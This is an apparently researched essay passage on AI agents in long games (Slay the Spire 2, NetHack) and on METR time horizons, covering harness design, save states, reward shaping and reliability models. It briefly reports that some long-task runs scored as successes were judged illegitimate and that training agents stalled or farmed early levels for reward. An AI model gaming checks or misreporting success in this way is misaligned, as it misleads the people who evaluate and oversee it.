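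Better data exist for *Slay the Spire 2*, a roguelike released in early access in March 2026. The player builds a deck of cards, fights with it over about 50 floors, and can carry a few single-use potions. The community website Spire Codex collects files of finished runs, which include the potions left at the end. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a collection of 2,768,599 runs published by mid-November. It filtered the runs, worked backwards from each final inventory to reconstruct what the player was carrying on each floor, and used the results as practice positions for a program.

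The same files could be used to count how many people die with unused potions. That count alone would exaggerate hoarding, because even perfect play in the three-fight example leaves the item unused in half of the deaths, and some potions wouldn't have helped in the fatal fight. Potions left over after a win are even harder to interpret, because the player evidently didn't need them. The evidence on people is therefore limited. Hoarding is probably common, but how many runs they lose to it is unknown.

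### What programs do with their potions

Fixed rules can make a program hoard items even though it has no fear of running out. *12 Hours Running a Slay the Spire 2 AI* describes a rule-based bot that kept dying with two to four unused potions, including some that would have dealt 20 damage or blocked 12. The bot's developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on it for about 12 hours. Loosening the rule on item use made no measurable difference, and neither did changing five other settings.

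A new order of play within each turn did help. The bot first killed any enemy it could, then blocked only enough to cover the incoming damage, and used everything else to attack. Average damage per fight fell from 13.4 to 7.1, and the median floor reached rose from 7.5 to 15.5. Leaving potions unused was a real fault, but it was probably not the bot's main problem, because the bot was losing so much health in ordinary fights. The account also doesn't say how many extra potions the bot drank under the looser rule, so the experiment is a poor test of what potions are worth.

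AlphaDefect, the program that Chen, Yu and their team trained, is far stronger. It learned by trial and error, with one network for each of the game's six characters. At the highest difficulty, the networks won 62% to 77% of runs without searching ahead, compared with 11% to 20% for runs that people uploaded. During training, the program lost 0.1 points for each potion it threw away without picking up another soon afterwards. This penalty was small compared with the roughly 7 points that a won run earned in total, and it didn't reward drinking a potion at the right time.

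Other parts of the training gave conflicting incentives to use or save potions. Half of the game processes usually played practice fights, whose reward gave no credit for leftover potions. These fights alone would teach a network to drink every potion it had in every fight. In full runs, though, wasting a potion early could lead to a loss later. The networks also practised the last two boss fights as a pair with a single score, so a potion saved in the first could help in the second.

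Those two bosses accounted for between 47% and 68% of each character's losses. In one set of 1,500 games, the Defect character lost to the first boss 3.4% of the time and to the second 14.4%. If a potion could remove the danger of one boss, drinking it in the first fight would leave an 85.6% chance of winning both, while saving it for the second would give 96.6%. No real potion is that strong, and the loss rates already reflect whatever potions the network drank, but the difference shows why saving a potion can be right even in a boss fight.

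Chen and colleagues also took 241 positions from which the Defect had lost to these bosses and replayed them with the same cards, potions and hit points but new random outcomes. The network won both fights 41% of the time, and a solver that could see the outcomes in advance won both 79% of the time. Most of these characters could therefore still have won, at least with perfect foresight. The test doesn't separate the effect of potion timing from that of card choice.

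### Language models and scarce resources

Evidence on language models is mostly anecdotal. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2, and What It Says About AI* describes a few games played soon after the game's release. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 faced a boss with a countdown that it could delay by spending energy on a special card. It chose to see what happened at zero and ended its turn to save energy, even while noting that energy doesn't carry over between turns. It died in four turns. In the formula, V_with and V_without were equal, so there was no reason to save. The model had the relevant fact but didn't use it, though it had also failed to recognize that the countdown was deadly.

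The same model timed a potion well in another fight. It made a strong enemy take 50% more damage, then drank a potion that strengthened its attacks for one turn, and played a card that struck twice. Two episodes can't establish a general tendency, and models have since improved. By October 2026 the best of them won up to 35% of runs at the highest difficulty, according to results from the research group Epoch AI that Chen and colleagues cite.

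Benchmarks often don't test whether a model knows when to use scarce items. In *Orak* (2025), a set of video games for testing language models, the model playing the original *Slay the Spire* chooses cards, but a fixed rule decides when to use potions, so the scores can't show whether a model hoards them. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* tested models on combat from the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons and graded them partly on how well they kept track of resources. A model needs an accurate count to spend resources well, but it can have one and still spend them badly. The test also covered only combat, with full campaigns planned for later, so it couldn't show how well a model saves resources over a long adventure.

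Two other accounts offer weak evidence at best. *AdaRefiner* (2023) reports that in a game similar to Minecraft, an agent guided by a language model had enough wood for a workbench but waited to build it until it found more resources nearby. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f criticizes a strong *Slay the Spire* program for preserving its resources poorly in one of 100 sample games.

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides full records of 298 games of *Slay the Spire 2* played by language models. At the lowest difficulty, the paper's agent won three of ten games without stored advice and six of ten with written strategy guides for particular situations. The samples are too small to rule out luck, and the comparison didn't isolate potion use. Anyone who searches these games for hoarding also has to check what made each choice, because a typical run had 67 calls to the model for strategy,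 while ordinary code or a faster model tier with less context handled roughly 500 other decisions.

A more direct test would be to replay the same fight many times with and without the potion, continuing each version to the end of the run. AlphaDefect's software can already save a character's cards, potions and hit points and start a fight from that saved state with new random outcomes. With enough repeats, researchers could estimate V_with and V_without for real positions and count how often human and AI players kept a potion they should have drunk.

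## How did a language model survive a complete game of NetHack?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt. It played version 3.6.7 through a text terminal on Hardfought, a public game server, as a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver. Kenny, a programmer who has never won a game of NetHack, set up the attempt.

According to Kenny, the first attempt also came close to winning. The server's record of the winning game has a 9 September time stamp in its file name. On NetHack servers this stamp usually marks the start of the game, so the run probably lasted about twelve days, at roughly 3,000 turns a day.

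A public server holds the saved game, so a player can't copy the file and restore it after dying. The server also publishes its own record of each result. Astra therefore won under ordinary permadeath, and the evidence doesn't depend on Kenny's word alone.

In a *Vaguely Aligned* post dated 30 January 2026, Kenny described building an earlier harness called Glyphbox, which had ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring. None of its games came near a win. For the September attempts, Kenny wrote no code and didn't read Astra's code. Astra's own harness sent commands in batches, used helper programs for routine work and kept notes in files. Astra could also read NetHack's source code.

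The same model did much worse without such aids. *PRO-LONG* reports that Astra's best game of five scored 20.61% on BALROG's public leaderboard, where agents have only a short memory and no tools. By BALROG's measure, people who get equally far win about a fifth of the time. The comparison suggests that the harness mattered a great deal, but the two setups differed in too many ways to show which part of it made the difference.

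### Stopping a batch when something changes

A model that chose every action separately would need tens of thousands of calls for a game of 37,140 turns. At one turn per action, batches of 30 would cut that to about 1,240 calls. Batching is dangerous because the game continues between the model's updates. If a monster arrives at a random point in a 30-turn batch, about 15 turns pass on average before the model receives an update. A monster that deals two points of damage a turn would take 30 hit points in that time, enough to kill many early characters.

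Kenny describes Astra's method as batching "without blindly holding down a key". *PRO-LONG*, a study of memory in AI agents, gives exact rules for a similar system. Its agents could submit at most 30 actions at a time. The software cancelled the rest of a batch if the character took damage, changed dungeon level or met a new monster, or if one action used several turns. The model had instructions to send only one or two actions when testing something uncertain.

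These rules catch most ordinary trouble, but some dangers trigger none of them. For example, a cockatrice already in view when a batch begins doesn't count as a new monster, and its hiss can start turning the character to stone without reducing hit points. A long batch could then use up the few turns in which prayer can still stop the petrification. A safer rule would also stop the batch whenever the character's condition changed or a known monster came within reach.

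Sending key presses in batches has another weakness, because the same key can do different things at different moments. In the *PRO-LONG* setup, engraving "Elbereth" took eleven actions: the command, a choice of tool, eight letters and the enter key. If an unexpected message that requires a key press appears partway through, the game may apply the remaining letters to the wrong prompt. The software therefore needs to check that the game is waiting for that particular input before sending it.

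Even rare oversights add up over a whole game. In the earlier example, a run has 200 dangerous moments. If the stopping rules miss 1% of them and one in five misses is fatal, an agent that otherwise plays perfectly will finish only about 67% of its runs.

### Helper programs and the cockatrice problem

Code is good at walking to a staircase, keeping track of explored rooms and comparing hit points from one turn to the next. It performs the same checks every time, but it also repeats any programming error.

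Suppose a helper program keeps attacking a neighbouring monster until the monster dies or the character falls below half its hit points. This works well against jackals. But if a nymph has stolen the character's weapon and the monster is a cockatrice, the first bare-handed punch turns the character to stone. The hit-point check doesn't prevent this because the character is at full health before the punch.

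Hitting a cockatrice with a sword is safe, but hitting a floating eye with one can paralyze the character, and the paralysis doesn't lower hit points at first. The agent's loop therefore has to check both the target and the weapon before each attack.

A list of monsters the loop may attack is safer than a list of monsters it must avoid. Leaving a deadly monster off the avoid list may end the run, whereas leaving a harmless one off the attack list only slows the game, because the loop stops for the model to make an unnecessary decision.

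The *PRO-LONG* agents could also write helper programs, and their instructions suggested using code to parse the map, record stairs and search for routes. They still had to handle emergencies themselves. In one game, a troll stood next to a character with 11 of 40 hit points, and the agent zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into another kind at random. The gamble was probably a good one, because a troll can deal more than 11 points of damage in a turn and is stronger than most of the monsters it could become. Prayer would not have healed the character, because 11 of 40 hit points is not low enough.

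### What the source code can and cannot tell an agent

An agent that can read NetHack's source code can look up exactly when a prayer works or which monsters are deadly to touch. Checking the code corrects false beliefs that would otherwise lead the agent to make the same mistake in every emergency.

The code contains the rules but not the hidden facts of the current game, such as where the stairs are, which potion is healing or how far the prayer count has fallen. The agent has to estimate that count from the turns since its last prayer, so it needs a reliable note of when it prayed.

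In rare cases, a player can use the code to control luck, which ordinary source reading does not allow. Ryan and colleagues describe SWAGGINZZZ, a program that won as a Tourist in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers and manipulating them with actions that took no game time. Developers soon blocked this trick.

Human experts also read NetHack's source code, so Astra's access to it was normal, but it limits what the win shows. Astra played a well-documented older version and could consult the rules. The game therefore tested whether an agent can apply known rules for a very long time, not whether it could work out NetHack's rules by playing or survive a game whose rules it couldn't look up.

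### Keeping notes in files

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a game of tens of thousands of turns produces far more than that. The software can summarize the old conversation, but the summary may leave out a detail that later becomes important. Kenny reports that Astra relied on files for its memory instead of one long conversation.

Some facts in NetHack stay important for thousands of turns. The agent needs to remember when it last prayed, where spare food is stored and why a particular door was left shut. If a note is missing, the agent may pray too soon or open the door. A wrong note can be worse, because the agent may trust it for the rest of the run.

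*PRO-LONG* tests software that adds every observation, action and result to a log file, which the agent searches with ordinary programming tools. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose in advance what to remember. Before praying, for example, it can look up when it last prayed, even if it didn't note the turn at the time.

The most detailed evidence on this method comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the full log and 24.0% with only the notes it made for itself. Erasing the agent's own files after every call lowered its score only to 40.7% with the log, but to 19.9% without it. The log was useful mainly because the agent could search it with code. When the agent could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised that to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

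Astra's own results on the puzzles also depend on memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between calls and condensed long conversations. The scores show how much useful information notes can lose, but because the puzzles have a reset button, they don't show how often such a loss would kill a NetHack character.

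A short prompt can be enough if the rest of the system is well organised. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that Cheng and colleagues' system kept each prompt to about 5,000 tokens, while competing systems exceeded 500,000. The systems also differed in how they grouped decisions and divided work between models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length.

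### Does a complete log keep characters alive?

*PRO-LONG* also tested the log in NetHack. Each agent played a "lifetime" of five consecutive games, and one group kept its log from game to game. The comparison group had the same model and coding tools and could save its own notes, but had no automatic log. Both groups received the same written advice, including warnings against resting near enemies and trading blows at low health. Each game ended at death or after 20,000 actions.

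The table gives the average, over all lifetimes, of the best score an agent reached in its five games.

| Model | Lifetimes in each group | With the full log | With its own notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log gave only a modest advantage in the first game, when there was no history to search, but the advantage grew over the later games. Several agents with the log scored below 5% in their first one or two games and then reached between 20% and 40%, while most agents without it stayed near the bottom. GPT-5.6 had the best single game, with a score of 40.8%, about twice Astra's best on the public leaderboard.

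However, all five games in a lifetime used the same seed, and the agent's instructions included this fact. An agent could remember where the stairs were and what had killed it in an earlier game. That knowledge would be useless in an ordinary new game, so the experiment can't distinguish better general judgement of danger from familiarity with one dungeon.

The scores also measure progress towards a win much better than they measure the risk of death, because an agent keeps its credit for depth even if it dies a moment later. Knowing the way to the stairs could raise the score without making the character any safer. Taking the best of five games also raises scores, even when nothing carries over from one game to the next. An agent with a fixed 10% chance of a good game has a 41% chance of at least one in five. The comparison group also had five tries, so this kind of luck doesn't explain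 the gap.

The limit of 20,000 actions would also have made a full win difficult. To finish a game as long as Astra's, an agent would need to average nearly two turns per action, even though many commands use no game time. A better test of survival would give each agent a new dungeon for each game, let it keep only its general lessons, and count how many characters were still alive after 5,000 or 10,000 turns.

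### How good is an agent that wins one run in three?

One win in three runs suggests a win rate of 33%, but the true rate could be very different. If the chance of winning is w in every run, the chance of at least one win in three runs is 1 − (1 − w)³, and the chance of losing the first two is (1 − w)².

| True win rate | Chance of a win within three runs | Chance of losing the first two |
|---|---|---|
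| 0.5% | 1.5% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 4.4% | 97% |
| 10% | 27% | 81% |
| 33% | 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1% |

A standard 95% range excludes win rates at which either chance falls below 2.5%, leaving rates from 0.84% to 84%. The range includes both the average player on a public server, who wins about 1.5% of serious games, and marvin, whose quoted win rate is 81.4%. For a run as long as Astra's, it corresponds to between one fatal turn in about 7,800 and one in about 216,000.

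Astra's first run, which came close to winning, is further evidence of skill. Only about 2.06% of human games in the nethack.alt.org records reach Gehennom. If the first run got at least that far, Astra reached the late game in two of three attempts, which a player with the average human chance would do about once in 800 sets of three. This calculation is only a rough guide because "close to winning" is imprecise, but it makes a win rate near the bottom of the range much less likely.

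The three runs may also have had different chances of winning. If Astra improved its programs or notes between attempts, the two losses are weak evidence about the version that won. The third run alone, one win in one attempt, rules out only win rates below 2.5%. Measuring a win rate of about one third to within ten percentage points would take around 85 runs with an unchanged harness. At twelve days each, that would take nearly three years if the runs were done one after another, though a researcher could run many at once.

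### Was the win narrow and lucky?

Ryan and colleagues argue that the wins by hand-written programs and AI agents, including Astra's, were "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and make the argument in a post promoting the company's own method of winning NetHack, so they have a commercial reason to make earlier wins look weak. But parts of their objection are sound.

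They are right about the role. A Valkyrie is one of the strongest starting characters, and being a dwarf helps too. Most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines are peaceful towards dwarven characters, which removes much of the danger from dwarves, the second most common killer on the public servers. One win with this character can't tell anyone how Astra would do as a Tourist or a Healer. Küttler and colleagues' test, with ten wins in a row by randomly chosen characters, would. (Roles don't explain every earlier win, though, since SWAGGINZZZ won as a Tourist, one of the weakest.)

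Whether Astra got a lucky seed is harder to judge. A player on a public server doesn't choose the seed, and three attempts gave Astra little opportunity to search for an easy one. If Astra could win in only one dungeon out of a hundred, it had about a 3% chance of getting such a dungeon in three tries. If it could win in one out of ten, the chance was about 27%. So extreme luck is unlikely, but moderate luck is quite possible. The records of the best human players show that most dungeons are winnable, but not how many of them Astra could win.

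The public record can help show whether Astra only just survived. Its game took 37,140 turns, close to the median for wins in one human tournament, so there was no obvious rush. The server's file for a finished game lists the character's final belongings and condition, and how many times an amulet of life saving undid a death. Kenny also published all three of Astra's runs. A researcher could use them to count how often the character was close to death, and to check how it escaped each time and whether it had another escape left.

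Such a count could be better evidence of Astra's reliability than the win itself. Suppose the character had twelve emergencies, each with a 5% chance of killing it. It would survive all of them only about 54% of the time, so the win would depend a good deal on luck. With two such emergencies, it would survive about 90% of the time. The server would record both games the same way, as an ascension by a dwarven Valkyrie.

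## What changes when an agent has many lives or can undo a death?

Permadeath can greatly raise the number of attempts a player needs to win, even though it makes no single danger worse. Suppose a game has 20 stages and a player passes each one 80% of the time. If every failure sends the player back to the start, a run succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so one win takes about 87 runs on average. The average run lasts 4.9 stage attempts, so a win takes about 429 stage attempts in all. A player who can save after every stage needs an average of 1.25 attempts per stage, or 25 for the whole game.

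With n stages and a pass rate of p, the average number of attempts under permadeath is

(1/p^n − 1) / (1 − p)

and with a save state after each stage it is n / p. The table gives both for 20 stages.

| Chance of passing each stage | Runs that succeed under permadeath | Attempts per win under permadeath | Attempts per win with save states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 429 | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 72 | 22 |
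| 95% | 36% | 36 | 21 |
| 99% | 82% | 22 | 20 |

Permadeath makes the weakest of these players do 17 times as much work, and the strongest only about a tenth more. It also makes long games much harder than short ones. In a 40-stage game, the 80% player would need 50 attempts with save states and about 37,600 without them.

A save state can also preserve a mistake. In the invented NetHack game, a save made when the elves appeared would have been useless because the character was already beyond rescue, but a player with an older save could have gone back to the staircase.

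### How a search finds a winning path

Search programs avoid this trap by keeping many saves. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes one such method for games with rare rewards. The program keeps an archive of every clearly different situation it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, explores from there and adds anything new to the archive.

The program tries no new moves on the way back to a promising place, because experimenting on the way often stops an agent from getting there. If 1% of an agent's moves are random and any random move spoils the trip, the agent completes a 500-move route in under 1% of attempts. In a simulator, the program can skip the trip by restoring the saved state, as *First return, then explore* (2020) explains.

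Ryan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Antithesis's system can find a path to victory within five minutes of real time on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. The median time on the seeds where it succeeds is under two minutes. The system runs software on a deterministic hypervisor, a simulated computer on which the same inputs always give the same result. It can therefore go back to a saved moment, try different key presses and continue from the more promising branches. A person or an AI agent writes a partial description of the task, and the search fills in the rest.

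Save states let an agent succeed with very unreliable instructions. Suppose a win takes 20 hard stages, and the instructions get the character through each one only once in 50 attempts. The agent would need about 1,000 attempts with save states, compared with about 10^34 runs without them.

Winning through search is different from surviving with only one life. The search produces a list of key presses that wins one particular game but is useless in a new dungeon, and the character may have died thousands of times before the search found that list. The search can also test where each move leads before choosing one. Suppose a character has to choose between two dark corridors ten times in a game, and one of the two is deadly each time. The search tries both, while a player with one life and no information about the corridors survives all ten choices about once in a thousand games.

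Antithesis's 80% is therefore not comparable with the similar win rate quoted for the expert player marvin, or with GPT-6 Astra's one-life win. Ryan and colleagues criticise the earlier wins for relying on lucky seeds, but their search also relies on luck, which it produces by replaying a fight until the monster misses. Their result fits the evidence from human winning streaks that most NetHack dungeons are winnable, and the search may only need more than five minutes to win on the remaining seeds.

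Unlimited retries don't guarantee success, because a save just before an obstacle helps only if the search sometimes tries the moves that get past it. *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes how Antithesis' system raced through five stages of the game and then got stuck at three crushing machines that a five-year-old could probably get past.

### Producing luck on demand

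Players were using save states to control random outcomes in NetHack long before Antithesis's result. In tool-assisted play, players run a game in an emulator, reload whenever something goes wrong and keep a recording of the best attempt. In a 2011 submission to TASVideos, a website for such recordings, one player wrote that the whole game is balanced around players being unable to undo an action, so save states break it "wide open".

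The submission was an April Fools' joke. Its maker ran over four million automated retries to get a game in which a Tourist automatically picks up a magic sword on the starting stairs and dies from touching it before the player has control. The maker estimates that this happens in about one game in three million. A more serious recording on TASVideos reaches ascension in 2,071 turns. The unassisted record at the time was 2,130, and the Quest alone requires at least 2,000 turns.

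SWAGGINZZZ, the program that won as a Tourist in 2019, used this method on a public server that didn't let players restore their games. Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues explain in *SWAGGINZZZ* that the server started each game from one of about 4.3 billion seeds. A Tourist begins with enough random belongings to identify the seed, which the team looked up in a database of about 100 gigabytes that they had built. They could then run an identical game on their own computer.

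A team member played the first turns offline, retrying as often as necessary, until the character stood at a fountain next to a wall. The program then took over. It copied the running game and had the copy attempt one phase, such as getting a wish from the fountain. If the copy failed or the character died, the program discarded the copy, used up one random number by walking into the wall, and tried again with a new copy. Walking into a wall takes no game time, so the program could retry indefinitely. Once a copy succeeded, the program repeated its moves in the main game and had a new save state.

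With so many retries, the program could use very crude tactics. In the sanctum, the character jumped blindly towards the altar and tried to kill the high priest with one blow. The winning game on the server took 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds. For the first six minutes, the character stood still while the team looked for a suitable fountain offline. The server recorded one life, although copies of the character had died many times elsewhere.

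The method worked only while the copy and the server's game stayed identical. For example, the monsters in an ants' nest depend on when the game began, not on the seed, so a plan that worked in one copy could fail in another. The team quit several games on the server after bugs made the two versions diverge.

### Learning from millions of ordinary lives

A program can also learn from many lives without undoing a death. It plays a game to the end, adjusts its network and starts another game. Amber Eye, a program for the original *Slay the Spire*, learned this way. 8e9f trained it for about a month on one desktop computer, over about 13.8 million games. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need more than 1,500 years to play that many.

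Amber Eye won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting, including 19 in a row, which suggests a true win rate between about 83% and 94%. It had one life in each game and did not know the seed or the upcoming random numbers.

Learning stalls when an untrained program is rewarded only for winning. If it wins one game in a million, it will win about 14 times in 13.8 million games. Every other game gets the same score, whether the character died in the first fight or at the last boss, so the scores don't show which losses came closer to a win. Amber Eye's training therefore needed reward shaping, which means extra rewards for results short of victory.

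Craftax, a research game inspired by NetHack, rewards 67 achievements, from collecting wood to defeating a final boss. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) ran an untrained network for 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each, and it never earned 53 of the achievements. The easy ones gave it rewards to start learning from. After 20 billion steps of training, enough for at least 200,000 games, it earned 71% of the available reward and reached dungeon level 6.

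Rewards for progress can also lead a program to win less often. AlphaDefect, the *Slay the Spire 2* program, earned about 3 points for progress during a winning run and 4 more for the win itself. Suppose one style of play always reaches the last boss and beats it half the time, for an average of 5 points. Another style wins 65% of its runs but dies early in the rest, with half a point each time, and averages only 4.7. Late in training for one character, Chen and colleagues gave the progress points only if the run was won. Under that rule, the first style averages 3.5 points and the second 4.6, so the style that wins more often scores higher.

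### What frequent death does to training

When most runs end early, a program gets little practice with the end of the game. In 1,000 runs, a player with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 stages attempts the first stage 1,000 times and the last about 14 times. Chen and Xie (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, a separate project from AlphaDefect. At the lowest difficulty, the third-act boss accounted for 7% of one network's decisions and 59% of its losses.

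To address this, Chen and Xie started about half of the practice games partway through. The software stores a game's seed and the actions that led to a position, then replays them to return to it. It chooses these starting points mostly from the parts of the game where the network loses complete runs. To test this rule, they trained 18 networks from scratch, nine for each of two characters, on equal numbers of decisions. The table shows the average share of complete games that each group of three networks won, with every game played from the ordinary start.

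| Where practice games began | Regent | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Half at saved positions, spread evenly over the game | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Half at saved positions, mostly where runs were lost | 10.5% | 5.6% |

Saved positions alone made no difference for the Regent. Concentrating them where runs were lost helped the Regent in all three comparisons, but barely helped the Silent. Each group had only three networks, so the size of the Regent's gain is uncertain.

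The stage where a program loses most often is also an imperfect guide to what it should practise. Chen and Xie describe a two-stage game in which the player passes the first stage 60% of the time and the second 50%. The first stage ends 40% of runs and the second ends 30%, because fewer runs reach it. Yet raising the second pass rate by ten percentage points increases the overall win rate by six points, while the same improvement in the first increases it by five.

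AlphaDefect's practice fights start from saved positions but use new random outcomes, so the networks can't memorise what happens next. Removing these fights late in one character's training made no clear difference to the win rate. But that network had already trained on 600 million decisions, so the fights may matter more earlier in training.

Frequent death can teach a program to stand still. Suppose it gains one point for getting past a danger, loses one for dying, and is so weak that it survives only 20% of dangers. Going on earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while staying in a safe room earns zero. The program learns to stay, so it never gets the practice that would make going on worthwhile. Discounting strengthens the effect, because the penalty for a death far in the future counts for very little now.

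Awarding points for safe activity can also keep a program from progressing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper.

Designers can reduce the penalty for death and limit stalling. Chen and Xie subtract 0.1 points for a death, compared with 1 point for a win. They also count a training game as lost if a fight lasts 150 turns or if the program repeats an action 30 times outside combat. With a death penalty of 0.1, continuing in the example above is worth 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 points, so the program leaves the room. If it dies, it still loses everything it could have earned later in the run.

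### What still helps when there is only one attempt

Skill learned over many lives carries over to a single attempt if the practice closely matches the real task. AlphaDefect trained on the game's own code, and its networks won 645 of 866 games on a public livestream, close to the 642.5 that Chen and colleagues expected. Errors in moving a network to the real game can undo much of this preparation. The Regent's network won 11 of 28 games when a loading error had erased part of what it had learned about cards and relics, and 117 of 151 after the error was fixed.

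Looking ahead also works with one life. Before a move, a program can simulate many possible futures and count how many end in the character's death. It needs a good model of the rules, but it doesn't need to reload the real game. AlphaDefect's search reshuffles the hidden cards and random numbers in each simulation so that it doesn't discover what will actually happen. This search raised the win rate by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the character. Knowing the actual future helps far more. In the replayed boss fights, the solver with perfect foresight won nearly twice as often as the network.

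It is hard to use a search's results to train an agent that plays well without searching. Chen and Xie had another team's search program play the final bosses from positions their own networks had reached, and it won 138 runs, compared with the networks' 112. They then trained the networks to imitate the program's moves. In a later test from identical positions, the retrained networks won 122 runs and the original networks won 148. Similarly, *Go-Explore* includes a second phase of training because a path that wins once may fail when the game's randomness changes.

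A language model may need far fewer lives of its own because it can start with knowledge that people gained by dying and wrote down. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the highest difficulty of *Slay the Spire 2*, GPT-6 Astra played 11 games through Chen and Xie's text interface, without a wiki or tools. It lost all of them but reached floor 34.5 on average. Chen and Xie's networks, each trained on roughly a billion decisions or more, averaged floor 32.8 on the same seeds and won one game. Eleven games are too few to show which was the better player, but Astra got about as far without any of that training. A model has less of this advantage on a task that nobody has written about.

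Relying on save states works in other tasks only when they have something equivalent, as ordinary computer work often does with version control and backups. An agent that has learned to rely on reloading may take too many fights when it can't reload. If it wins each fight 90% of the time, only about 12% of its characters will survive 20 fights. Restarting practice games from saved positions doesn't have to teach this habit, as long as each death counts as a loss and the agent can't undo it.

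## Does reliability fall at a steady rate over other long tasks?

NetHack's server logs record the turn on which each character died, so they show how the risk of death changes during a run. Most evidence on other long tasks comes from tests that give an agent many tasks of different lengths and record only whether it finished each one, not when it failed.

The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the 50% horizon is the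 task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent may take much less time than a person would.

### The latest time horizons

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

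The exact lengths were already uncertain before this update. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had few very long tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long ones. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that set. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

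Time horizons are much shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. It also quotes a finding that, on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, which means the long end of the scale is inflated.

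Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models can do with 80% success. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had to infer the METR-based estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, which may explain part of the gap.

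Some of the gap could also come from impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. If 15% of the jobs employees give an agent can't be done, the agent must finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant risk of failure, that alone would make its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length.

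Failure in these tests also depends a good deal on which task the agent gets, so repeating the attempt won't help much. GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed ones half the time, its chance of passing a random task three times out of three would be 37.5%, compared with 12.5% if every attempt were an independent coin toss. Khanal and colleagues quote a similar pattern for GPT-4o on a set of shop customer-service tasks. It succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight of eight attempts, while independent attempts would have given about 2% for all eight.

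### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. In Ord, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. This is the survival formula for NetHack turns with human minutes in place of turns. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

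S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the model, the horizon for any other success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth.

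Ord thought this pattern would arise if a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. It would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented constant risk as a rough starting assumption and noted that it didn't fit the people who had attempted METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant risk would have predicted only 0.4%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the group may have mixed strong and weak workers, which makes the risk appear to fall, as it does in pooled NetHack games.

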